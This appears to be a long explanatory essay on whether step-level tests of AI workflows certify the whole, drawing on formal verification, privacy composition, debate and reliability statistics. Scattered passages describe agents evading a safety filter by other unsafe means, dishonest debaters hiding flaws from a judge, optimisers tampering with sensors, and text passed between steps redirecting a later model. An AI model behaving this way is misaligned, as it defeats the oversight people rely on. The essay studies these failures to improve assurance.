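# Whether Testing the Separate Steps of an AI Workflow Certifies the Whole

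## What is inferred when tested steps are taken to certify a workflow

An AI workflow is a job that AI models, ordinary software and people do in several steps, ending in one result or decision. In a hospital, one model may summarise a patient's notes, a second may suggest diagnoses from the summary, and a physician may then decide what to do. Each model usually comes with its own test results, but the workflow as a whole can easily go untested. Whoever buys or approves it then has to infer how well the whole will do from how well the parts did.

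### Steps, handovers and tests

A step is a part of the workflow that takes an input, returns an output and can be tested alone. A handover is the transfer of one step's output to another step as input, including anything lost or reformatted on the way. The combiner is the person who joins, weighs or approves the outputs. In a step test, the tester supplies the inputs to a single step. In an end-to-end test, the tester runs the assembled workflow and judges its final result.

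A step's test inputs may differ from its in-use inputs, meaning those that earlier steps pass to it when the workflow runs. Liakopoulos and Yadwadkar (2026), in *DAGGER*, a method for estimating the quality of workflows built from language models, put a number on the difference. They draw the workflow as a graph, with a model at each node and an arrow wherever one model's output feeds another. For each model $j$ they define $\alpha_j$ as the probability of a correct output given a correct input. For each arrow from $i$ to $j$ they define

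$$f_{ij} = \frac{P(\text{output of } j \text{ is correct} \mid \text{input of } j = \text{output of } i)}{\alpha_j}$$

A step test on clean inputs measures a model's accuracy, $\alpha_j$. In use, when the model takes its input from an earlier model, its accuracy is $f_{ij}\,\alpha_j$. If $f_{ij}$ is 1, the handover loses no accuracy, and it can exceed 1 when the earlier model's output helps more than the reference input did. In measurements on pairs of small open models across three question-answering datasets, $f_{ij}$ for one pair was 0.91 on the first dataset and 0.63 on the second. For another pair it fell to 0.39, so the second model in that pair kept about two-fifths of its tested accuracy.

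Certifying a workflow means stating, on evidence, that it meets a specified standard under specified conditions of use. ISO/IEC 17000:2020, as reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, similarly defines attestation as issuing a statement that "fulfilment of specified requirements has been demonstrated". ISO uses "certification" only for written assurance from an independent body. Its *Conformity assessment* describes testing more narrowly, as helping to determine one or more characteristics of an object.

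Measuring a workflow produces a number without committing anyone to a standard. For debugging, hamel.dev's *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?* advises checking first whether the whole system met the user's goal, then scoring the individual steps to find out why it fails. A step score used this way only has to locate the fault. Certification requires much more of the same score, and the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker doubted that testing could certify a program at all. *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy* (Weyuker, 1986) states that the purpose of testing is "to uncover errors, not to certify correctness".

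### An invented example

In an invented case, a hospital wants help with patients who arrive with chest pain. A summariser condenses each patient's notes, and its designers told it to leave out normal findings so that a busy reader sees only what is wrong. A diagnosis tool then uses the summary to name the most likely cause. Its makers built and tested it on full notes, where physicians also record normal results, so it treats any missing finding as "not examined".

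Testers check the summariser on 1,000 notes and find no false statements and no missing abnormal findings. They run the diagnosis tool on the same 1,000 full notes, and it names the right cause in 950. In the workflow, the tool reads the summaries instead. Suppose the right diagnosis for 200 of the patients depends on a normal finding, such as a normal level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The summary omits this finding, so the tool treats the blood test as not done, leaves a heart attack at the top of the list, and gets all 200 diagnoses wrong. It is still right for 95% of the other 800 patients, or 760. The workflow's accuracy is therefore 76%, and $f$ is 0.76/0.95, or 0.80.

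The score drops by 19 points only when the two design choices are combined. With full notes, the tool scores 95%. A tool that took a blank to mean "normal" could also score 95% on the summaries, provided that somebody had examined every patient. The drop is an interaction effect, which is a change in the whole workflow's performance that does not equal the sum of the steps' separate effects.

Both conventions exist outside the example. The College of Nurses of Ontario's *Who decides the use of charting by exception?* accepts a method in which nurses document only what falls outside expected norms, provided clear policies define "normal". But NSO's *Charting by exception* warns nurses that a plaintiff's attorney may apply the premise "not charted, not done". Software designers also have to decide how to treat a missing entry. *A Symbolic Inference System for AI Decision Support* describes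 a tool for assessing children with visual impairment of cerebral origin that counts a missing result as no evidence either way and represents a documented normal finding separately. The records behind the tool did not consistently show why an entry was absent.

A better test of the summariser might not have caught the problem, since the omissions were intended. Even unintended omissions are hard to catch with the usual automated methods. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. They then tested eight designs of AI judge, a second model that reads the consultation transcript and the note and flags problems. The judges saw each flawed note and its correct version separately. They scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the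 flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%.

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) reports a real experiment close to the invented case, with the error running in the other direction. One model added an unconfirmed diagnosis to a note in a patient's hospital record as an open possibility. A second model then read the record and summarized the hospital stay. Planting the diagnosis put it into 24.6% of the summaries when it was of a kind that often accompanies the patient's main diagnosis, and into 16.1% when it was unrelated. Standard quality scores for the summaries did not detectably change. A clinician who reviewed 24 of the cases thought only 14 of the planted diagnoses were genuine overcalls. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and five of the seven looked likely to prompt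 unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. Because the researchers planted these errors, the rates measure how easily such an error passes through, not how often one arises.

### Why people test in parts

People test steps separately largely for practical reasons. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, argues that an end-to-end score shows that something failed but not which component to fix. Software engineers separate unit tests from integration tests for the same reason. Whole workflows can also have too many versions to test. A workflow with three steps and three candidate models for each has 27 versions, and in one case that Liakopoulos and Yadwadkar measured, their quality ranged from 46.5% to 66.5%. Six steps with ten candidates each would give a million versions. Components can also be reused in other workflows. Rosenblum (1997), in *Adequate Testing of Component-Based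 Software*, lists reuse among the traditional attractions of building from components, along with simpler maintenance and faster development.

Ought (2022), the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, made a more principled case. It placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum from those in which people break a task into steps they understand and supervise each one, to those in which an optimiser tunes the whole system for its final results. Ought favoured supervising steps for two reasons. First, outcome data are hard or impossible to get for forecasts over decades and for policy and theoretical research, so people can judge only whether the steps are sound. Second, people can write down only proxies for what they want, and a capable enough system will raise its score on the proxy by whatever route is easiest, which might include tampering with the sensors.

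The essay was about training and supervising systems, but its first reason also applies to certification and is hard to rebut. Ought's example was the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers and astronomers expected it to work because its modules and deployment plan were well understood, not because they had watched very similar missions succeed. In such cases, evidence from an end-to-end test would come too late to use, so reasoning from the parts is the best anyone can do.

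That example depends heavily on the plan, though. The engineers understood how the modules fit together, which the chest-pain testers did not check. Ought's own argument has a similar condition, that people can reliably reduce long tasks to short ones. Ought also conceded that one could "almost always do better through end-to-end training", at least on any one metric, and that such training soon leaves components that nobody can interpret in isolation. A step test on a component like that may not measure anything stable. One reader replied to Ought that limited human supervision might be better used to specify the outcome well. Ought's idea has lasted nonetheless, and *Thoughts on process-based supervision* notes that it now also goes by the name MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

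The sooner outcomes are known, the weaker the case for relying on step tests alone. A hospital can usually learn within days whether a patient with chest pain had a heart attack, so its case is much weaker than a forecaster's.

### What end-to-end tests miss

A workflow can also get the right result for bad reasons. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a model may reach a correct answer through memorisation, a spurious correlation or flawed reasoning whose errors happen to cancel, and that final-answer accuracy cannot distinguish these cases from sound reasoning. Suppose the invented diagnosis tool also tended to play down heart attacks. On the hospital's current patients, this tendency might roughly offset the effect of the missing normal findings, and the end-to-end score would look fine. The score would then drop if someone corrected the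 tendency or the mix of patients changed.

Some evaluators grade a model's reasoning as well as its answer. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) says that a correct answer with materially invalid reasoning should score poorly on the relevant items. It also cautions that the reasoning a model writes out may not be the process that produced its answer. Inspecting written steps therefore provides weaker evidence than changing a step's input and checking whether the output changes.

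End-to-end tests can also leave a step almost untested. Weyuker describes a program with a sorting routine that only ever receives data already in order. Tests of the whole program, however many, run the routine only on sorted data, so they don't test it adequately. This is harmless for a certificate as long as the conditions of use stay fixed. If someone changes an earlier part of the program so that unsorted data reaches the routine, the old results no longer cover it.

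*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends end-to-end tests to measure overall quality and component tests to show where to focus improvements. This is sensible advice for developers, but it treats component tests as a debugging tool and leaves open what they could add to certifying a workflow.

### The inference and its five premises

Put plainly, the inference is that each step passed its test, the steps are joined in a known way, and so the workflow meets its standard. As it stands this does not follow. It needs five further premises:

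1. Representative inputs: the testers gave each step inputs like those it gets in use.
2. Known pathways: the steps affect each other only through handovers that somebody has examined.
3. Bounded joint failure: the testers know how the steps' failures coincide, or at least have a limit on it.
4. A property that carries over: the property wanted of the whole follows from the properties that the step tests checked.
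5. A combiner who performs as assumed.

Rosenblum proved a version of the claim that representative inputs matter. A set of tests can be adequate for a component on its own but inadequate for the program that uses it, because the tests may exercise some of the code only through inputs that the program never sends. Conversely, tests may cover everything one program uses in a component and still be inadequate for the component in general. This makes reuse somewhat less attractive, since a component's test results do not automatically apply in the next workflow.

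Pathways between steps are easy to miss when the steps share a store of data. Liu and colleagues observe that models now both read from and write to the medical record. A note that one model writes today may be part of another model's input next month, and a diagram of today's workflow may not show that connection.

Joint failure matters most where one step is supposed to catch another's mistakes. If two checkers each miss 5% of errors, 0.25% of errors get past both when their misses are independent, but 5% do when they miss the same errors, twenty times as many. Testing each checker separately gives the same 5% miss rate in either case.

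The fourth premise can fail even when every step does what its test required. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a framework for studying how AI agents in a company interact, describes a customer who receives credits from several service agents. Each credit is within its agent's approval limit, but together they exceed the company's cap on compensation. Further testing of the agents against their own limits would not reveal this. An end-to-end test might also miss it if it checked only whether the customer's problem was solved, so the framework records task completion separately from the breach. Assume-guarantee reasoning is a formal way to establish this premise. It shows that each part meets its guarantee if the others meet theirs, then checks that the parts' assumptions and guarantees match.

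The chest-pain certificate might rely on the combiner, here the physician, to open the full notes whenever the tool lists a heart attack. The two models' test results provide no evidence about whether a busy physician will do that when given these particular outputs.

Theory cannot settle how often the premises fail together badly enough to matter. Weyuker took it as an axiom that adequately tested parts do not always make an adequately tested whole. Rosenblum objected that this describes the worst case and not the general one, since the axiom requires only that some such programs exist. There are real examples, including one in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025), where a diagnosis system built from the best-scoring parts reached 67.7% accuracy and another combination reached 77.4%.

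The invented example violates the first premise. Testing the diagnosis tool on the summariser's output instead of full notes would have prevented the false certificate, because the tool would have scored 76% and failed its step test. Data on joint failures would not have helped, because the summariser never failed by the standards of its own test. Whether the example also violates the second premise depends on what counts as examining a handover. Checking only that the summary arrived complete and in the right format would have missed the fault, but checking what a blank means in each step would have found it without running any patient cases.

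Developers can fix the workflow itself at the same point. *Thinking Like a Clinician* (2026) prompts its summarising agent to include normal findings that help rule out major conditions, such as "Troponin negative", and tells it that a diagnostic team will use the summary. *EHRSummarizer* (2026) proposes labelling each section of a record summary with its status, so that a reader can tell a section with no data from one that the software failed to retrieve. Either change gives the diagnosis tool a kind of input that was not in its original test, so the testers would have to run that test again.

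## Formal results on when guarantees about parts combine

Since the early 1980s, computer scientists have studied when facts about a system's components imply a fact about the whole system. Their theorems all hold only under certain conditions, which are useful here because they show in detail what the five premises require.

### The assume-guarantee rule

Suppose component A delivers a property $p$ whenever its surroundings deliver $q$, and component B delivers $q$ whenever its surroundings deliver $p$. If an engineer connects them, so that each becomes the other's surroundings, it seems that the pair must deliver both. The computer scientist Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, sets this out as a rule, with the premises above the line and the conclusion below it. In the letters used here it reads

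$$\frac{\langle q\rangle\, A\, \langle p\rangle \qquad \langle p\rangle\, B\, \langle q\rangle}{\langle \text{true}\rangle\; A \,\|\, B\; \langle p \wedge q\rangle}$$

$\langle q\rangle A\langle p\rangle$ means that any system containing A that satisfies $q$ also satisfies $p$. $A\,\|\,B$ means the two components running together, and "true" means that the conclusion needs no further assumption. The advantage is that an analyst can check A and B separately without examining the combination.

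When the dependence runs only one way, this is a simple chain of reasoning, and it is sound. The dependence in the invented chest-pain workflow runs one way. The summariser's guarantee covers only abnormal findings, but the diagnosis tool assumes that its input also records normal ones. This gap is obvious when the guarantee and the assumption are written side by side, and because of it the rule supports no conclusion about the two tools together.

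Guarantees about parts may not combine when each part depends on the other. In Rushby's counterexample, $x$ and $y$ both start at 0. A waits until $y$ is 1 and then sets $x$ to 1, while B waits until $x$ is 1 and then sets $y$ to 1. A eventually sets $x$ to 1 if its environment eventually sets $y$ to 1, and B eventually sets $y$ to 1 if its environment eventually sets $x$ to 1. But when they run together, both wait forever. *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules* contains a simpler case, in which two components may behave in any way and both are supposed to guarantee the same property. Each trivially guarantees the property if the other does, but nothing ensures that it holds when they are combined.

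A hospital could create this kind of circular guarantee by accident. Suppose an AI checker passes doubtful drafts because a physician will read them, and the physician signs whatever the checker has passed. Each meets the guarantee that no bad draft gets out if the other catches it, but a bad draft can still get out because each relies on the other to catch it.

The usual repair is to use induction over time. McMillan, in *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (1999), allows a proof about one component at time $t$ to assume the other's property only up to time $t-1$. At time 0 there is nothing earlier to assume, so each component must satisfy its property without relying on the other. The proof for each later time then follows from the earlier ones. For the waiting pair, the proof fails at time 0 because A never sets $x$ to 1 on its own.

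In many real systems, two parts can depend on each other without making the proof circular, because each relies only on the other's earlier results. In the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for safety-critical electronics, clock synchronisation depends on knowing which computers are still in the group, and group membership depends on synchronised clocks. Rushby points out that each uses the other's result from the previous round. McMillan used a rule for this kind of reasoning to prove that every instruction in a processor design eventually finishes, with five small checks that took 3.2 seconds of computing. Rushby then proved the rule sound with a theorem prover. The rule is incomplete, meaning that some correct systems cannot be proved correct with it.

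Liu and colleagues describe language models that both read and write the same medical record, and these models also form a circle of this kind. The induction would require that the record start clean and that the models never add a false statement to a clean record. If each round instead has a 1% chance of spoiling a clean record, and nobody corrects anything, only about 37% of records are still clean after 100 rounds.

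### Certification has to cover failure

Rushby's *Modular Certification*, also from 2001, examines whether regulators could certify aircraft software in pieces. Manufacturers were moving from a separate computer for each function to shared computers, but regulators certified only the aeroplane as a whole. Rushby's initial answer was discouraging, because assume-guarantee reasoning is a tool for verification, which shows that things work correctly. Certification must also show that they cannot go badly wrong, even when other things fail, and failures can bypass the interfaces that the designers specified.

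Rushby's example was Concorde's tyres. The designed interfaces between the tyres and the rest of the aircraft were mechanical, through the wheels and the runway, and thermal, because hot tyres retract into the airframe after take-off. Requirements for strength, durability and grip on wet runways follow from these interfaces. But pieces of a disintegrating tyre can penetrate the fuel tanks in the wing, and no requirement on the tyre alone covers that. The hazard might not exist on a different aircraft, so the only way to find out is to examine the tyre on its aircraft, which means going back to certifying the whole. Rushby concluded that modular certification in its most general form is infeasible.

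A narrower version holds for software functions that share a computer. It requires partitioning, which means that the computer and its network stop a failed program from writing into another program's memory, monopolising the processor or blocking communication. This protection has to come from outside the programs, because nobody can rely on a failed program to leave the others alone. With partitioning, a faulty program can harm the others only by sending them bad data or by doing its own job badly.

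Each component then needs guarantees for abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. A thrust reverser may normally use sensor data from the engine controller, but it also checks that the data are intact and recent, and takes a safe action if they are not. The chest-pain tool had no guarantee for abnormal conditions. If its makers had built it to withhold a diagnosis whenever the troponin result was missing, the 200 wrong diagnoses would have been 200 requests for the full notes, a much smaller problem.

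Finally, one component's failure must not set off a chain of worsening failures. Rushby gives each guarantee a level, with 0 for normal service and higher numbers for worse, and grades internal faults in the same way. If a component has internal faults at level $i$, and every component it interacts with delivers level $i$ or better, then it must also deliver level $i$ or better. An engine controller that drops to level 1 may cause the thrust reverser to drop to level 1, but the reverser's drop must not then cause the controller to drop to level 2.

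One of the simple engineering habits behind this is to set a stored value to zero after reading it, so that the next read shows whether anything new has arrived. This defines in advance what an empty field means, which nobody did for the chest-pain summaries.

Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems*, divided unexpected interactions into those that use an unanticipated pathway and those that involve unanticipated behaviour along a known one. Partitioning addresses the first kind but not the chest-pain fault, where the summary arrived through the intended channel but meant something different at each end. For the second kind, Rushby suggested monitors and wrappers and, where possible, proof that the interaction is correct.

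The same paper includes a small example that bears directly on AI checkers. In a self-checking pair, two identical processors do the same calculation, and a comparator shuts the pair down if their answers differ. Rushby began with no assumptions, let an automated tool search for ways to get a wrong answer out, and added an assumption each time the tool found one. Four assumptions were enough. One was the obvious assumption that when both processors are faulty, their answers differ. Another was that if both receive the same input, it is the correct input. A third ruled out the case where two healthy processors receive different wrong inputs and happen to compute the same wrong answer. Engineers can remove that case by having the comparator check the inputs as well.

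Suppose the hospital buys a second diagnosis tool as a cross-check and feeds it the same summaries. This breaks the assumption about a correct shared input, and the two tools can agree on the wrong diagnosis for the same patients. If both tools run on the same underlying model, the assumption about differing answers is doubtful too. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran two copies of one model in a two-agent workflow and found that both failed in 90.0% of the missions where at least one failed. Rushby could call a matching double fault extremely improbable because his pair guards against random hardware faults. Copies of a model share weaknesses, so both can go wrong without anything passing between them, and partitioning cannot prevent that.

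### What a language model would have to guarantee

A language model fits this scheme only if it has a stated assumption about its inputs, a guarantee that holds whenever the assumption does, and a weaker guarantee for when something has gone wrong.

How hard it is to check that a step meets its guarantee depends mostly on the guarantee. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives an easy case. The guarantee is that an agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit, assuming that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data. Each refund is a tool call that includes an amount, so ordinary software can detect a violation. If the software also blocks the offending call, the software enforces the guarantee, which then holds however badly the model behaves. A hospital could similarly block any order for a drug on the patient's coded allergy list. A guarantee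 such as "the summary contains everything the next step needs" is harder to check, because nobody has a program that decides whether it is met, and what it requires changes whenever someone replaces the next step.

Writing such requirements formally is already a weak point. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and reports that on one benchmark, language models translated plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. The review found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for a whole task. In one study of agents that handle transactions, a filter stopped 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents finished fewer than one task in twenty both safely and correctly, because they got around the filter by other unsafe means. The reviewers give most of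 their main claims the lowest certainty rating, so the exact figures may not hold up. But the gap between a safe action and a safely finished job comes back to the fourth premise. The refund contract has the same gap, since every refund can be within its limit while the customer's problem stays unsolved.

Another response is to settle for guarantees that hold with some probability. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, describe a care-home robot that has to visit three rooms and bring water where someone needs it. One layer checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules. A second checks that conditions in the building allow the plan, and a third controls speed and force while the robot moves. If $U$, $O$ and $F$ stand for the three layers keeping their guarantees, then

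$$\Pr(\text{safe}) = \Pr(U)\cdot\Pr(O \mid U)\cdot\Pr(F \mid O, U)$$

This formula is exact and does not assume independence. But the second factor is the second layer's success rate on plans for which the first layer met its guarantee, and the third is conditional in the same way. An evaluator has to estimate both rates from inputs seen in actual use, or from test inputs that closely match them. The formula makes the first premise explicit but does not show that it holds.

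Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in their scheme. Someone has to re-estimate the probabilities after every model update. The standard statistical formulas don't apply, because each action in a run depends on the ones before it. The scheme also covers only a single agent. When several agents exchange messages, the first layer certifies that a human authorised the task, but nothing certifies what the agents tell one another. This is a serious gap for workflows that pass free text between steps, because a language model takes in data and instructions through the same channel, so text that one step writes as data can change what the next step does.

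The hardest guarantee to give may be the one about how a component behaves when it fails. A broken engine controller can often be detected by its stale or impossible readings, but a wrong summary can be as fluent as a correct one. Rushby observed that systems with layers of backup often cope very well when a subsystem fails cleanly and less well when it misbehaves. Language models tend to fail in the second way unless something else turns the bad output into a refusal.

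In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that critical systems may need fewer than one failure in a billion demands, and that testing cannot show this without a near-complete understanding of how the components work, which they consider infeasible for machine learning at present. They would therefore trust the AI parts as little as possible and surround them with simpler guards, some of them conventional software that engineers can assure by established methods. In the chest-pain workflow, a few lines of code could copy the latest troponin result from the laboratory system into the diagnosis tool's input. This works less well for findings recorded only in a physician's free text, because the guard would have to interpret the text. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the same difficulty for self-driving cars, since a guard that must detect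 other vehicles usually depends on machine learning too.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) explicitly takes the model's outputs as given and certifies only the ordinary computation between them and the final decision. Such a certificate could be valid for a workflow that correctly calculated a risk score from a model's incorrect summary.

### Properties that combine and properties that do not

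Whether guarantees add up also depends a great deal on which property they are about. Differential privacy is the best-behaved example. A randomised procedure $M$ that publishes statistics is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $x$ and $x'$ that differ in one person's data, and for every possible output $y$,

$$\Pr[M(x)=y] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')=y]$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that the output reveals little about whether any one person's data went in. If an organisation publishes $k$ such results from the same data, each with its own independent randomness, the probabilities multiply and so the exponents add:

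$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_k$$

That is essentially the whole proof in *Composition Basics*. Ten releases at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ therefore have a total $\varepsilon$ of at most 1.0. One release can raise the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.11, and all ten together by at most 2.72. Near, Darais and colleagues add the $\varepsilon$ values of two releases in the same way in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, their slides on draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2015) goes further and characterises how overall privacy degrades with the number of queries.

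We can know the total privacy loss without an end-to-end test. *Why Privacy Needs Composition* connects this to the worst-case definition of privacy, which covers every dataset and every output, so unrepresentative inputs are not a concern. Somebody still has to count the releases. If two hospital departments publish statistics about the same patients without knowing about each other, both can stay within their own limits while the patients' combined loss exceeds what either department approved.

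Fairness guarantees combine much less reliably. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, require people who are similar for the purposes of a task to have similar chances of each outcome. They consider two advertisers, one for jobs and one for groceries, that compete for a single slot on a page. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally qualified, and the job advertiser bids for each with probability 0.8. The grocery advertiser bids for Ana with probability 0.7 and for Ben with probability 0.2, because Ana buys far more groceries. When both advertisers bid, the grocery advertiser wins. Each advertiser is fair at its own task, but Ana sees the job advert with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and Ben sees it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

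Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks with non-trivial measures of similarity, there are classifiers that are fair in isolation but unfair in competition, whatever the tie-breaking rule. Their remedy is to pick one of the tasks at random and run only that task's classifier. If each task comes up half the time, Ana and Ben each see the job advert with probability 0.4, even though the classifiers haven't changed. Components that look unfair can also sometimes form a fair system, so failing a step test for fairness doesn't prove that the workflow is unfair. Combining parts can hurt accuracy too, since a fixed rule for merging two calibrated predictions can do worse than the less accurate of the two.

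Cryptographers met this problem earlier and changed their definitions. In a sealed-bid auction held by electronic message, for example, a sealing method can pass a test in isolation because nobody can read a sealed bid or alter their own after sealing it. That test includes only one bidder, so it misses the possibility that a rival could copy the sealed message without reading it, submit the copy, and open it by copying the first bidder's opening.

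Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, proposed a stricter standard. It compares the real protocol with an ideal version in which a perfectly trusted party carries out the task. An outside "environment" chooses everyone's inputs, sees their outputs and exchanges messages with the attacker throughout. The protocol is secure if, for every attack on it, there is an attack on the ideal version such that no efficient environment can tell the two apart. Because the environment can represent whatever else is running, Canetti could prove that a protocol meeting this standard stays secure inside any larger one. However, Canetti and Fischlin showed in the same year that no two-party protocol for committing to a hidden value meets the standard without some trusted setup, such as a random string that everyone shares.

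Similarly, privacy and cryptographic security guarantees combine because their definitions account for a part's surroundings. A test of an AI step usually reports an average over one set of inputs, without accounting for the surroundings. In *Composition of Critical Properties*, Rushby distinguishes properties that a single run can violate, such as "no refund above the limit", from secrecy of information flow, which depends on comparing many possible runs. A monitor can stop a run before it violates a property of the first kind. But a diagnostic accuracy of 95%, like secrecy, depends on many runs, so a monitor that watches one patient's case can't enforce it.

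Safety in the everyday sense can be lost when safe components are combined. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents may together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone, when it requires something from each. For instance, one agent might hold coded patient records and the other the table that links codes to names. Spera grants that the mathematics is not new. Of 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several capabilities at once, so the structure is common, although the figure doesn't measure how often the result is dangerous. Spera concludes that architectures that validate components one at a time have no formal guarantee of safety, which is right for this kind of property but too broad for properties like differential privacy. The paper also includes a fast method for checking a combination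 before anyone connects the parts, but it needs a complete list of what each part can do and how those abilities combine. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that AI models that evaluators judge safe individually can be unsafe in combination.

### Reasoning that people check step by step

In at least one field, mathematics, checking the steps certifies the whole. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks every inference in a proof. Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several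 independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Nobody had to follow the proof's 17 million lines to know that the theorem is true. The kernel accepts a step only if its conclusion follows with certainty from what the proof has already established, and only if each earlier result has exactly the form in which the step uses it. It therefore checks the handovers between steps as well as the steps. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, that the proof uses no extra axioms, and that the kernel is sound. The first of these is a small instance of the fourth premise, because a flawless proof of a slightly wrong statement would pass every other check.

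Ordinary arguments lack this protection, even when every step looks fine. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, encountered this problem while studying debate, a proposed way of supervising AI in which two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. A dishonest debater could make an argument with so many steps that the honest debater knew it contained an error but could not find it. The judge then can't tell whether the argument is flawed, because a debater could just as easily claim that a correct long argument contains a mistake somewhere.

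Factoring shows how this can happen. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes. Quick tests prove that it is not prime, but they do not reveal a factor, and no published method finds one in reasonable time on ordinary computers. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no factor between 2 and its square root. To support this, the debater claims that there is none in the lower half of that range and none in the upper half, then splits each half again in the same way. Every split is logically valid. The opponent knows that one of the two halves contains a factor, but picking the right half every time amounts to factoring the number. A judge who samples the smallest pieces will find them all correct, because only one among an astronomical number is wrong. The step test would then have a 100% pass rate even though the conclusion is false.

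*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a partial solution. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover must then pick a claim whose probability it disputes and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. The estimator can therefore defeat a bad argument without locating the flaw, as long as the prover cannot find a systematic error in its probabilities. Under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. The main assumption is stability, which means that tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not change the conclusion. The factoring argument lacks this stability because a single false piece overturns it. The result therefore helps with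 questions that have a robust argument behind them, and anyone relying on it has to show that their question has one.

### A proposed calculus of safety claims

Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (AAAI 2026) proposes a way to combine evidence about AI components automatically. Each claim becomes a structured record with the property, a description, the metric, the value, a link to the evidence and the context in which the claim holds. A "composition calculus" then computes claims about the system through three operations. Propagation updates a claim when a component changes, aggregation merges claims about parallel components, and dependency makes one claim conditional on others.

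The record-keeping is useful because it uses a cryptographic fingerprint to tie each claim to the exact model or dataset tested, so no one can unknowingly apply an old result to a new version. When a component changes, the software can find and recheck every claim that depends on it.

The calculus is weaker than its name suggests, because Zhao stipulates its rules without proving them sound. Zhao's example of aggregation is a voting ensemble of two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6. The paper assigns the ensemble the lower score, 0.6, as a conservative choice, but taking the minimum can overstate an ensemble's robustness. For example, three models that vote by majority might each be right on 60 of 100 attacked images. If all three are right on the same 40, and exactly one is right on each of the other 60, the majority is right on only 40. The minimum rule would certify 60%. It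 fails because it ignores how the models' errors coincide, which is the third premise.

Propagation works better in Zhao's case study of a chatbot that answers from a document collection. Merging 8,000 documents at 95% accuracy with 2,000 new ones at 80% gives 92%, which is correct for the collection as a whole. But the chatbot does not retrieve all documents equally often. If users mostly ask about recent matters and half of the documents it retrieves are new, the accuracy of the retrieved documents is 87.5%.

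The dependency rule has a logical slip. As Zhao writes it, a valid claim that the chatbot is "truthful" implies that the data are accurate and retrieval works well, so both conditions are necessary for truthfulness. The example deployment check then treats them as sufficient, although a chatbot can retrieve an accurate document and still misreport it.

The most convincing safeguard in the case study is a monitoring service that checks samples of the chatbot's live answers after release, and it does not use the calculus. In Zhao's scenario, the error rate rises from 2% to 5% while every claim about the separate components still holds. The rise breaches a 3% limit and triggers an automatic return to the previous version.

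## What step-test numbers imply statistically about the whole

Suppose each of a workflow's ten steps is right 99% of the time, and the steps are in series, meaning that the result is right only if every step is. The usual way to estimate how often the whole workflow is right is to multiply the step rates, and *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) does this to get 90.4% for ten steps and 36.6% for a hundred. The calculation assumes that steps fail independently, so one step's failure on a case doesn't change the probability that another step fails on it. For steps in series, this assumption matters less than one might expect.

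### Ten steps at 99%

The steps' success rates limit the success rate of the whole workflow, even if failures aren't independent. If ten steps each succeed on 99% of cases, the workflow gets between 90% and 99% of cases right. The result is 90% if each step fails on a different 1% of cases, and 99% if all ten fail on the same 1%. Assuming independence gives 90.4%, which is close to the lower limit, so a cautious tester can use 90% and assume nothing about dependence. The lower limit is useful only when the failure rates add up to a small total. For a hundred steps at 99%, the limits are 0% and 99%.

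Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the exact figure for two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$\Pr(\text{both succeed}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

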